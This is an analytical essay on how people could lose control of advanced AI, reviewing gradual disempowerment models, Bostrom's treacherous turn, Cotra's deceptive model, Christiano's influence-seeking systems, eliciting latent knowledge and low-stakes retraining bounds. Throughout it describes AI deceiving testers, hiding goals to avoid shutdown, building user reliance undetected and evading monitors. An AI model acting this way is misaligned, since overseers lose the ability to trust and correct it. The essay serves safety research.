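EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a mathematical model in 2026 of whether people can keep control of advanced AI. It covers only AI labour used to build more AI. Some of this labour is cooperative and helps make the next generation of systems easier to oversee and correct. The rest is uncooperative and makes them harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself in the next generation. Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative behaviour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, but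 the model includes no leakage in the other direction.

In simplified notation, the uncooperative part of new production is:

F = (1 − O) × (L + kq)

Here q is the current uncooperative share of AI labour, k is how well that labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour, and L is leakage. O is the fraction of misbehaviour that people have found and fixed. With each generation, q moves towards the uncooperative share of everything newly produced.

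A small leak can lead to a much larger share of uncooperative labour. In an example with invented numbers, people have fixed 20% of misbehaviour, cooperative and uncooperative labour reproduce equally well, and 5% of cooperative labour leaks. Ignoring human labour and any work that gets thrown away, the uncooperative share q settles where q = 0.8 × (0.05 × (1 − q) + q), which is about 17%. This is more than three times the size of the leak because uncooperative labour also copies itself. Halving the leak lowers the share to about 9%.

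EleutherAI's central estimate assumes that at the start 5% of AI labour is uncooperative and people can observe half of the misbehaviour. AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year. About 1.4 years later, the uncooperative share passes 10%, which EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as the threshold for high risk. The share settles at around 25%. It would stay just under 10% if leakage were half the estimate, if uncooperative systems were about 30% worse at reproducing themselves, or if detection and repair worked three to six times better than assumed.

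In this model, control passes from people to AI gradually, in what EleutherAI describes as a long process that people have to manage continuously. Observed misbehaviour usually rises along with actual misbehaviour, so people get some warning. However, for every simulated path that ends well, there is one that looks almost the same but ends badly.

EleutherAI acknowledges several weaknesses in the model. Several important inputs are based on weak proxies. The model treats all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which isn't true today, and the uncooperative share would stay small if only a fraction of misbehaviour ever became self-reproducing. It also holds safety policy fixed, although people who saw misbehaviour rising might well spend more on preventing it. Its results change smoothly partly because the equations contain no sudden events. One of its predictions has some support, since Anthropic's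 published model documentation shows newer audits finding more misbehaviour in the same AI model.

The model also counts behaviour as uncooperative only if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it. So its uncooperative outputs are unacceptable ones that current overseers miss, unlike the sound business decisions in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. EleutherAI thinks the model could perhaps be adapted to gradual disempowerment but hasn't tried to adapt it.

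### Whether people would see the trend

Overseers can track the combined effects of many outputs as well as judge each one. Governments publish labour's share of GDP, for example, and a fall from 60% to 30% would be widely reported. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, treats slowness as an advantage because people could study the problem as it unfolds and use powerful AI to help solve it, whereas they might recognise a sudden AI takeover too late to respond. It therefore suggests leaving most of the work until the problem is under way.

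Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out how people organise, resist and change course. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs might force a change of policy before it does.

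This is a strong objection to any forecast of uninterrupted decline. Both scenarios include opposition, but it always loses. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, while Kulveit's group suggest that AI-equipped states might stop protests before they grow. Neither account shows that resistance would usually fail, though Jedlička doesn't show that it would usually succeed. He concludes that the future could branch in more ways than these scenarios allow.

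It is also hard to know what to measure because, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, people often lack an outside reference point for how well a society serves its members. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same difficulty for armed forces, where small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and suggests that long-term statistical tracking might then detect it early.

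Even a known trend may not get a response. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions favour prominent problems with small consequences over obscure problems with large ones. It argues that better management of attention wouldn't fix this, because automated institutions would come to treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay and remove it. This prediction has little evidence behind it so far.

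I expect people would see a falling labour share. They would find it harder to agree that it is dangerous while most people are getting richer, and before the economy depends too heavily on AI to reverse course.

### Whether honest AI advisers would warn them

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if developers make AI that is truthful and does what people want, presidents and the heads of AI companies would have superintelligent assistants warning them that their current course led to disaster. Only a few dozen people would need to agree on a response. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them negotiate.

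Kulveit replied in the comments that it matters whose interests the AI serves. A government's AI might serve the government as an institution, leaving its human leaders to rubber-stamp decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that. The writer of the notes then asked why leaders wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

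The notes also include an argument against their main position. Companies might stop selling truthful AI because its warnings made them look bad. Customers might prefer AI that flattered them, and might take warnings from people with more truthful systems as attacks on their status. Rival countries might be unable to trust each other's AI. To verify a foreign system, an AI would need to inspect its code and training data, but the foreign country would have no reason to give an unverified AI that access.

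The writer found this case more convincing than expected but still thought it unlikely to be a major risk. AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check it, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also want truthful AI for their own use.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows mathematically how an adviser could gain influence without giving any advice that looks alarming. His adviser can only send messages, and its reward is the user's approval. The model tracks ε, the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice:

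next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

In the first term, reliance fades at rate δ when the adviser does nothing to maintain it. In the second, a message builds reliance at strength η, with less effect as ε approaches 1. In each round the adviser gives either the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. The less helpful answer earns less approval now, but a more reliant person gives higher approval later.

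In Oberman's numerical example, a reliance-building answer lowers approval by 0.1 units and closes 1% of the remaining gap to complete reliance. Full reliance adds 1 unit of approval per round, reliance doesn't fade, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. If the person starts with no reliance, building it is never worthwhile for an adviser whose memory resets after 15 rounds, but it is worthwhile if the memory resets after 16. If the relationship never ends, Oberman's formulas give 64 reliance-building answers in a row, after which the person follows the advice about 47% of the time.

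Oberman proves that a safeguard limiting each message to the adviser's current level of influence would never block anything, which follows directly from how he defines the limit. More usefully, he shows that a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway. Even the strictest check on how much each message changes the person's behaviour would miss such a message. A fixed cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose from then on, and short enough sessions remove the incentive to build reliance, but neither undoes changes the adviser has already caused.

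Oberman's model doesn't refute the notes, because they assume an honest adviser and his is trained to win approval. But it suggests that training on user ratings wouldn't reliably produce the kind of adviser the notes assume. The model is very simple, with one person, one measure of reliance and no data from real users.

### Whether owners and voters would keep their power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would still own companies, land and shares even if wages disappeared. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to these owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages very low, and governments could tax them at more than 50%. People with money would still decide what to buy, including which culture to consume, and people with official positions would still run the state. Power would probably become extremely concentrated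 in a few people. The writer guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though AI is aligned are about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit answered that people can keep formal power after losing real power. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in the 13th century, when the king had a real say over the money. It still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides how to spend the money. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so owners' security depends on how reliable the state is. Culture also shapes what people want to buy, so having money doesn't protect their preferences from influence. Kulveit mentions anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power, that influence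 political discussion in the United States.

Widespread ownership isn't guaranteed either. Another commenter, replying on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time.

A different commenter thought the example of the king supported the opposite conclusion. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. On this reading, rulers lost power through violent events that everyone noticed. The kings noticed too, but this didn't save them because their opponents were stronger. The example therefore supports the claim that overseers would notice the steps toward a catastrophe, but counts against the idea that noticing is enough to prevent it.

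Even if the critics are right that a few owners and officials would stay in charge, everyone else could lose their influence without anyone seizing it. The notes accept this, and describe the mechanism as much more convincing when it explains how most people could lose power while elites let markets and competition run. The objection therefore changes who is harmed more than how the harm happens.

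The remaining disagreement is mostly about how well aligned AI would have to be. Kulveit thinks the scenario works even with AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. The notes treat gradual disempowerment as much less worrying than power-seeking AI if systems were that well aligned. They also argue that mildly misaligned AI might not stay that way for long, because millions of AI researchers could work on alignment for years while the gradual process played out. Those researchers would probably either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would bring back the threat of a hidden takeover. The notes allow that mild misalignment could persist if alignment kept getting harder as AI systems became more intelligent and their work more complex.

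## The view that the decisive step is hidden or understood too late

A hidden takeover, unlike the slow decline that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe, has a decisive moment when someone could stop it if they understood what was happening. Bostrom, Christiano and Wentworth disagree about why nobody would stop it.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

Bostrom imagines a future in which driverless trucks and military drones cause occasional accidents. Investigators blame poor judgement by the AI, and engineers build smarter systems that make fewer mistakes. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, and the data support this conclusion. A research group then tests a far more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits its effects on the outside world. The AI behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the group releases it, with disastrous results.

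The group mistakenly treats good behaviour in the sandbox as evidence of good goals. An AI with hostile goals would behave just as well if it understood that its developers would otherwise shut it down. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 overview, likewise argues that an AI would defeat its own purpose by revealing such goals while people still controlled it.

Suppose, for illustration, that testers think there is a 10% chance that an AI has hostile goals, and that a benign AI would always pass their test. If a hostile AI would pass only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If a hostile AI would also always pass, the chance stays at 10% however many tests they run.

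Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might accept being shut down if it expected its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even stage a reassuring malfunction so that the engineers who studied the failure would trust the next system more.

The AI does not have to start out deceptive, either. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make a project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money, but later it realises that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. No earlier test could have found this plan, because the AI had not thought of it yet.

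In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher objects that the argument may prove too much. Sceptical theists say people can't conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems so, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Danaher thinks Bostrom similarly blocks the inference from seemingly safe behaviour to safety. Bostrom allows that an AI could fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities, and adjust its thinking if it suspected that programmers were monitoring it. Taken literally, this means a self-driving car could already be hiding its abilities and waiting to act. Danaher says people could treat this conclusion as absurd and revise the idea, or accept it and stop AI research altogether.

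His objection works against the claim that good behaviour is never evidence of safety, but not against the more modest claim that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as a system gets better at working out what its testers want. If the modest claim is right, there is far less reason to distrust good behaviour from a 2015 self-driving car than from a system that can plan over months and knows how its developers evaluate it.

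Experiments with simple agents give the argument little support. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn by reinforcement learning. The evaluation team built simple environments containing an observer and set the rewards so that an agent would gain by turning. The agents did not learn to turn, although the team could easily plant the behaviour by poisoning the training data or having the agents imitate examples. Agents this simple may have been unable to predict what an observer would do, so the result is weak evidence about more capable systems.

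Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, explains how ordinary training could lead a capable model to deceive its overseers. She imagines a company training a model, Alex, on human feedback across many tasks. Because Alex learns how its training works and its raters make systematic mistakes, it earns the most reward by always appearing safe and deceiving them where they can't tell. After deployment, many copies of Alex speed up research until people no longer follow the details, and seizing control becomes the better strategy for them.

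If people stopped an attempt in time, Cotra expects the company to give Alex a large negative reward, which would probably make it more patient. She assumes that the company races ahead with only basic precautions, but says she isn't claiming that these assumptions are true. Her story describes what might happen by default and leaves open how much difference better precautions would make.

### Useful systems that seek influence

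The second part of *What failure looks like* describes a danger spread across many AI systems. A policy (a way of choosing actions) that seeks influence for itself would score well in training, because doing its job is a good way to gain influence.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would find policies that seek influence. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to do so, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. He is somewhat reassured that training changes policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Once it was that sophisticated, though, a little more influence-seeking might raise its score as much as a slightly better understanding of the intended goal.

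If developers gave more responsibility to systems that seemed nice, seeming nice would become the best way to gain influence. Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems", and says they depend on the suppressor knowing more than the system it is trying to catch. If AI becomes more sophisticated than people, AI will have to do the suppressing, and it will be subject to the same training pressures.

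In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) said he expected AI to do most of the monitoring of other AI even if things go well. The main question is whether the monitors would fail at the same time as the systems they watch. He also described how punishing misbehaviour could backfire. If a person gives an AI a low reward for breaking a server, the AI may learn not to do such things, or it may learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that people would detect. Christiano said it was unclear which it would learn.

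In the 2019 story, influence-seeking systems start by earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Society can cope with these failures until it depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. If a city's payment system goes down, technicians can normally repair it while the power grid, hospitals and police keep working. But if AI runs all of these and also does the repairs, and they all fail in the same week, there may be nobody left who can restart them.

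Christiano expects the systems' behaviour to change at that point because they would then gain more by securing influence after a collapse than by continuing to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack would probably set off the collapse, since society would be least able to recover then. The failure of a few systems would make conditions less like those in which the others had trained, causing more to fail. Frightened people would make further mistakes.

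Everyone would notice this collapse, but too late to reverse it. Christiano says it would differ from an ordinary disaster because powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

People could also lose control without any visible destruction. As armies and government offices become more automated, leaders depend on machinery they don't fully understand. A general might give an order that the machinery doesn't carry out, and the government's response would rely on the same machinery. Regular drills might not reveal the problem beforehand, because a system seeking influence would have good reason to obey during a drill. At the electricity utility described earlier, a day without the AI would show how much the staff depended on it, but not what it would do in a real crisis.

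The least certain part of the story is why so many separate systems would turn against people at once. Their incentives might change at the same moment, and developers might have trained them in similar ways, but they still might not all act together. Christiano himself says that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely. In 2023 he thought that people would probably be all right if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned against them at once.

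### Harm that nobody is thinking about

Bostrom and Christiano both describe AI that knows it is working against people. In August 2022 Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, argued that an AI could instead cause human extinction without thinking about people at all, as a side effect of some large project. For example, it might remove oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting. He compared this to a Hawaiian plant that died out because people built nearby without considering it. Someone who could read the AI's every thought would find no plan to kill anyone, and would have to work out the consequences of a very complicated project themselves before they could raise the alarm.

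Shlegeris replied that the post blurred two claims. He mostly agreed with the first, that an AI would kill people because they were in the way rather than out of malice. He doubted the second, that it would gain a huge amount of power as a by-product of doing something else. He argued that people will be looking for power grabs, so if they miss one, the most obvious explanation is that the AI was trying to keep them from noticing. He accepted that a powerful enough AI could ignore human resistance, much as someone building a house ignores the ants on the site, but he thought this route to disaster was substantially less likely than deception.

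Wentworth imagined a policy dispute between himself and a few dozen people of much lower intelligence. At best they organise a protest. He studies the rules, finds the one or two officials whose agreement he needs and goes to see them. He has no reason to hide this from the protesters, because they don't know which officials matter. Wentworth expects AI to be that much more powerful than people, and he called this his crux. He doesn't think the gap has to be very large for AI to have this kind of advantage.

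Rohin Shah argued that the AI would have to think about people while they could still turn it off. The easiest plans usually involve asking people for more information or resources. If asking would expose the AI as misaligned, it has to choose a more laborious plan. It does so either because it is considering what people would notice or because training has given it habits that steer it away from asking. In the second case, overseers might have caught the habits forming during training.

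A commenter objected that companies would expect an AI to ask for more resources and would often provide them gladly. In reply, Shah imagined developers asking an AI to cure cancer. It requests another computing cluster and, when they ask why, says it needs to design a pathogen that will wipe out humanity, so they shut it down. If the AI lied about its reason, Shah said, it would probably be thinking about how to deceive them.

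The commenter then offered a less dramatic case, in which the AI finds that patients die when doctors overrule its recommendations and proposes a course that teaches doctors to follow them. Shah agreed that this kind of scenario was more realistic, but pointed out that it was no longer the one Wentworth had described. The new case is closer to the harm from acceptable outputs discussed in the previous section.

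Another reply in the thread weakens Shah's argument further. Most people never consider murder, so they don't need fear of the police to stop them. An AI could likewise never consider anything that people would obviously punish. It would seem well-behaved to anyone reading its thoughts, but its plans could still include harms that people wouldn't notice until much later. Shah's point about training still stands, since the AI would have had to learn somewhere what to leave out.

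### Ants, dams and server farms

Ants are a poor test of how far intelligence alone would protect an AI, because they are weak as well as unintelligent. One commenter pointed out that people have to take large, dangerous animals into account despite being much smarter. If an AI built a server farm and started setting up factories without considering people, a government could bomb it.

A reply on Wentworth's side compared people to bears whose forest is flooded by a dam. The bears are strong, but they can't stop the flooding because they don't understand that the dam is causing it. People might likewise see that something was going terribly wrong without knowing where to aim their weapons. Some would blame the AI, and others would say that only the AI could save them.

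The dam is a better analogy because the bears' problem is understanding rather than strength. But people can investigate causes in ways that bears can't, and they would already know that a powerful AI was at work. Another commenter argued that people, unlike other animals, have crossed a threshold by being able to think about any kind of problem, so they would notice threats to their long-term goals however intelligent the AI was. That seems too strong, since people can notice a threat and still misidentify its source.

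The server farm raises a harder problem for Wentworth. An AI that ignored people would presumably gather resources in the simplest way, which is fairly easy to recognise. A plan obscure enough to confuse every investigator would take extra work, and the AI would have little reason to do it unless it was thinking about investigators. This is a good argument about factories and data centres, but it is weaker where the technology itself is hard to understand, as with a new kind of fusion generator that has a deadly side effect.

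Other commenters doubted that a very intelligent AI could overlook humanity. Donald Hobson expected it to track every consequence that might matter to its goals, which would surely include human extinction. Wentworth answered with "lazy data structures", a programming technique in which a computer calculates a result only when it needs it. Kaj Sotala thought it odd for an AI to plan a takeover without ever considering how people might respond. Wentworth replied that people would react if an AI replaced the president, but mostly don't track the low-level physical outcomes an AI would want to control.

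Wentworth later told Shah that his argument applied even to mildly superhuman AI. The disagreement is therefore more about how big a gap in intelligence it takes before overseers no longer know where to look than about how intelligent AI will become. It also depends on where the AI is running, since Shah had more sympathy for Wentworth's argument once the AI was loose on the internet, on computers that nobody oversaw.

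### Whether asking the AI would help

Shlegeris suggested asking the AI whether it was misaligned, whether it would end up disempowering people, and whether people would be happy with the results of its proposed action. Developers could ask every five minutes if necessary. A capable AI should be able to answer these questions easily well before it became powerful enough to kill everyone by accident, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

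Wentworth replied that the AI might give a wrong answer without lying. An AI trained to predict text would produce whatever usually follows such a question on the internet, and people might mistake this for a report of what it knew. Shlegeris agreed about text predictors but thought that a dangerous AI trained to answer questions well would have to be thinking about deception.

Another commenter, leogao, separated three possibilities:

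- **The AI intends the harm.** Extinction serves its purposes, for example by preventing anyone from shutting it down. It will try to get around questioning along with other oversight, so a plain question probably won't help.
- **The AI foresees the harm and ignores it.** Asking would help if developers had a way to make it report what it knows. Without one, its answer may have nothing to do with its knowledge.
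- **The AI doesn't foresee the harm.** Even a perfectly honest answer would be wrong. The AI may have been careless, or the consequences may have been impossible to predict.

An AI could move from one of these cases to another. leogao pointed out that an AI that knew people would question it and shut it down might try to stop them, which would make the harm intended. Or it might look for plans whose harmful consequences it couldn't foresee itself. Reliable questioning could therefore push a capable AI towards plans whose harm questioning wouldn't reveal. For harm that nobody foresees, people would need other checks, such as small trials and independent experts.

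Overseers also have to know what to ask. Asking whether they will be happy with an outcome covers only the effects they would eventually notice. Wentworth thinks overseers will usually miss some important questions, and that they can't get the AI to suggest those questions without already knowing what to look for in its suggestions.

William_S, another commenter, proposed rewarding the AI for criticism that makes people unhappy with a plan. This would give the AI a reason to raise problems nobody had asked about. It could also lead the AI to make good plans sound bad, so people might need debate between AIs to separate real objections from false ones. He considered this problem hard but possibly solvable. The proposal would help most with harm that the AI foresees but has no interest in hiding.

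### Getting a model to report what it knows

Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. That sequence may keep the diamond safe, or it may let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there.

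To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering. If people could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still there?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways around them.

The obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions, on cases simple enough for people to judge with confidence. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training:

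- The *direct translator* works out what the AI knows and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on easy cases. When a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the people labelling the training data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

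Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the AI's own best guess. In simplified notation, an answer y to a question about a hidden fact Y is honest if

P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the AI observes)

for every other possible answer y′, where P is the AI's own estimate of probability. For a sufficiently capable AI with enough information, the honest answers are also the true ones. Developers might therefore hope to teach honesty by rewarding correct answers.

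Friedl and colleagues prove that this can't guarantee an honest AI. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training method that has no preference among equally capable systems may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn their pattern, every system that performs optimally in all conditions will simulate the evaluator.

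The theorem doesn't establish how often this would happen, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals instead of judging only its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The problem, for which they offer no solution, could be harder if the AI had very different concepts, since some questions might not correspond to anything in its picture of the world.

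*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a partial solution. Its AI reasons about hidden facts in explicit sentences, and the design separates claims about what is true from claims about what somebody said. Someone could then ask whether a diamond is in a vault and get an answer about the diamond rather than a prediction of what a guard would say. This works only for knowledge that the AI can put into words.

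To test such methods, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to withhold answers when they thought the overseer didn't know them. The models still had the knowledge, and the strongest one resisted extraction much better than earlier test models did. Finke and colleagues trained this behaviour deliberately, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training would produce it, but researchers can use the models as realistic practice cases.

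### A necessary step that overseers approve

These arguments are compatible with the claim that a catastrophe needs certain steps. Bostrom's AI has to leave the sandbox, and the vault's AI has to tamper with the camera to fake the video. But the researchers open the sandbox themselves, and the vault's owner approves the plan because the predicted video looks good, so the need for these steps doesn't protect anyone.

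The need for many steps makes a takeover easier to catch, but less so if the AI can choose how to carry them out. If a takeover needs 20 steps and overseers have an independent 10% chance of recognising each one, they have about an 88% chance of recognising at least one. If the AI instead carries out each step in a way they would recognise only one time in a thousand, that chance falls to about 2%.

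A fixed cap on what the AI can spend or access would still help, for the same reason as the circuit breakers described earlier. The cap works until the AI finds a way around it or persuades someone to lift it, and a long record of good behaviour makes people easier to persuade.

If an AI is hiding something, people could also look for signs of deception in its reasoning. Shlegeris thinks a dangerous AI would probably be thinking about deception, but he thinks this helps only if people can detect those thoughts by some means other than reading its outputs. The AI in Wentworth's scenario would have no such thoughts. One commenter suggested that a tool that could detect a wish to kill people could probably also detect whether an AI was trying to keep them alive. Overseers could then raise the alarm when that aim was missing. Another commenter agreed that this would answer Wentworth's concern,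 but warned that an AI might sincerely have the aim during testing and lose it later.

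## Whether small errors add up, and whether sampling would show it

An AI system that makes a slightly bad decision a million times can do as much damage as one that makes a single terrible decision, without ever having to hide anything. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano gives a mathematical argument that developers could keep this kind of damage small by retraining the system regularly, provided they can judge its decisions accurately.

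### The low-stakes setting

In Christiano's low-stakes setting, people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. No AI there can quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources. If one tried, continued training on new data would change its behaviour before anything irreversible happened.

In the formal version, the AI receives T inputs, one after another, and produces an output for each. Christiano defines three quantities:

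- U[t](y) is the expected utility, or how well things go overall, if the AI gives output y at step t and then behaves in an aligned way at every later step.
- ρ is a limit on how much U[t] can differ between two possible outputs at the same step, so it is the most damage that one decision can do.
- k is the retraining delay. Developers can train the AI on everything up to step t before it has to make the decision at step t + k.

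The goal is for total utility to fall short of what an aligned AI would achieve by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. The product ρk is roughly the damage the AI could do before retraining takes effect, and the guarantee is useful only if that damage is small compared with everything at stake.

Christiano measures a decision by assuming that the AI is aligned afterwards. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of reader's notes on the post, asks why he doesn't simply measure the harm each action causes. The notes describe a disaster with 100 preconditions that are harmless individually but catastrophic together, and leave open whether this counts as low-stakes.

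I think a setting where catastrophe requires a hundred preconditions does not count as low-stakes under Christiano's definition. Once 99 of them are in place, the AI's next output could decide everything, so ρ is enormous. The hundredth action may look exactly like the first, so checking that actions of that type are usually harmless cannot by itself establish low stakes. Kasirzadeh's weakened society is in a similar position when it meets a shock it would once have survived.

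### Why retraining limits the loss

The proof starts with an AI that is aligned throughout and swaps in the real AI's outputs one at a time. Suppose the aligned AI would achieve a utility of 100. The real AI's first output is slightly bad, so even perfect behaviour afterwards would reach only 99.5. Its second output loses nothing, and its third lowers the best achievable utility to 99.2. The total loss is 0.8, the sum of the losses at each step (0.5, 0 and 0.3).

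In general, the total loss is the sum over all steps of

U[t](aligned output) − U[t](actual output).

Researchers in online learning, the study of systems that learn while they act, call a sum like this regret. They usually define it as the gap between a learner's total cost and the cost of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a text on optimisation for machine learning, gives the standard result for a method called online gradient descent. After each decision, the method adjusts the learner a little in the direction that would have reduced the latest cost. If the costs are convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with no separate valleys to get stuck in, then

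regret ≤ 3GD√T,

where D is the width of the set of allowed choices and G limits how steeply the cost can change. This holds even if the next cost is completely different from the earlier ones.

If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. This is why Christiano isn't worried about the AI meeting unfamiliar situations in a low-stakes setting. It may behave badly until retraining corrects it, but a few mistakes do little harm.

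The argument is less rigorous in two places. Christiano compares the AI with an aligned model that changes over time rather than with a fixed choice, and expects similar methods to cover this. He also works through only the case k = 1 and thinks longer delays are basically the same.

### How long the guarantee takes to become useful

Suppose one decision can do at most 1 unit of damage and the retraining delay is 100 decisions. Ignoring constants, the bound after 10,000 decisions is 1 × 100 × √10,000 = 10,000. An AI that made the worst possible choice every time would also do 10,000 units of damage, so the bound rules nothing out. After 1,000,000 decisions, the bound is 100,000, compared with a worst case of 1,000,000. In general, the bound is lower than the worst case only when the number of decisions exceeds the square of the retraining delay.

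This worst case is probably too pessimistic about delay. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extend an earlier method that runs several copies of a learner in turn, so each copy gets its feedback before its next decision. *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) gives the limit on regret with this method as roughly √(kT), for a learner with a √T bound and a constant delay. In the example above, that is about 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, a tenth of the worst case. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, split regret into a learning part that doesn't depend on the delay and a drift part that does, and their results fit the same pattern.

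Joulani and colleagues also found that delay multiplies regret when conditions can change arbitrarily, but only adds to it when they keep coming from the same random source. An AI that changes the economy it works in is closer to the first, harder case.

Developers can already shorten the delay to a few hours. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reports in *Real-time RL for Composer* that it can release a new version of its model every five hours. Each version is trained using billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from users' sessions. But k is the delay counted in decisions, and a system that makes 100 decisions a second makes 1.8 million in five hours. A faster or more popular AI therefore needs faster retraining to keep k the same.

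### Whether neural networks keep adapting

The √T result assumes convex costs, and training a neural network isn't a convex problem. Christiano says he can't prove the bound for neural networks but expects a similar one to hold. He argues that if training fails to find the best network, this should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. A satisfactory alignment method would already need an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He thought the experiments he knew of broadly fitted this picture and said he would revise it if new evidence contradicted it.

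Some newer evidence on plasticity loss raises a difficulty. Networks can gradually lose the ability to learn new information after learning older information. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained language models on a series of languages and tested how well they could still learn Vietnamese. Models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual words, all eventually got worse at it. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. The loss also appeared when the mix of languages stayed constant.

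These models are tiny compared with leading ones, and developers can train a replacement from scratch. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found that raising the effective learning rate again, so that each update changes the network more, can restore much of the lost ability. So the evidence doesn't refute Christiano, but developers can't assume a single network will keep adapting indefinitely, and bad behaviour lasts longer in a network that adapts more slowly.

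### Harm that the judge cannot see

A more serious weakness is that Christiano's proof assumes a perfect objective, meaning someone can compute U[t] exactly for every output. He says this is impossible in practice because the effects of some decisions take years to appear, and he settles for doing as well as an aligned model in expectation. He wanted the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good enough objective.

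Suppose the utility's AI can choose between two suppliers. Their paperwork is identical, but one supplier's parts wear out slightly faster, a loss of 0.001 units per purchase. The judge gives both choices the same score, so retraining on those scores won't move the AI away from the worse supplier, however often the AI picks it. After a million purchases from that supplier the loss is 1,000 units, and after a billion it is a million.

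With the same ρ of 1 and k of 100 as before, this undetected harm starts out far below Christiano's bound and eventually passes it:

| Decisions | Worst case | Bound with a perfect judge | Undetected harm of 0.001 per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 million | 10 million |
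| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 100 million | 1 billion |

At 100 million decisions a day, the AI would reach 10 billion in 100 days. Whether the loss is catastrophic depends on what the units are and whether anyone can repair the damage. A steady loss of 0.1% might only make the utility slightly poorer.

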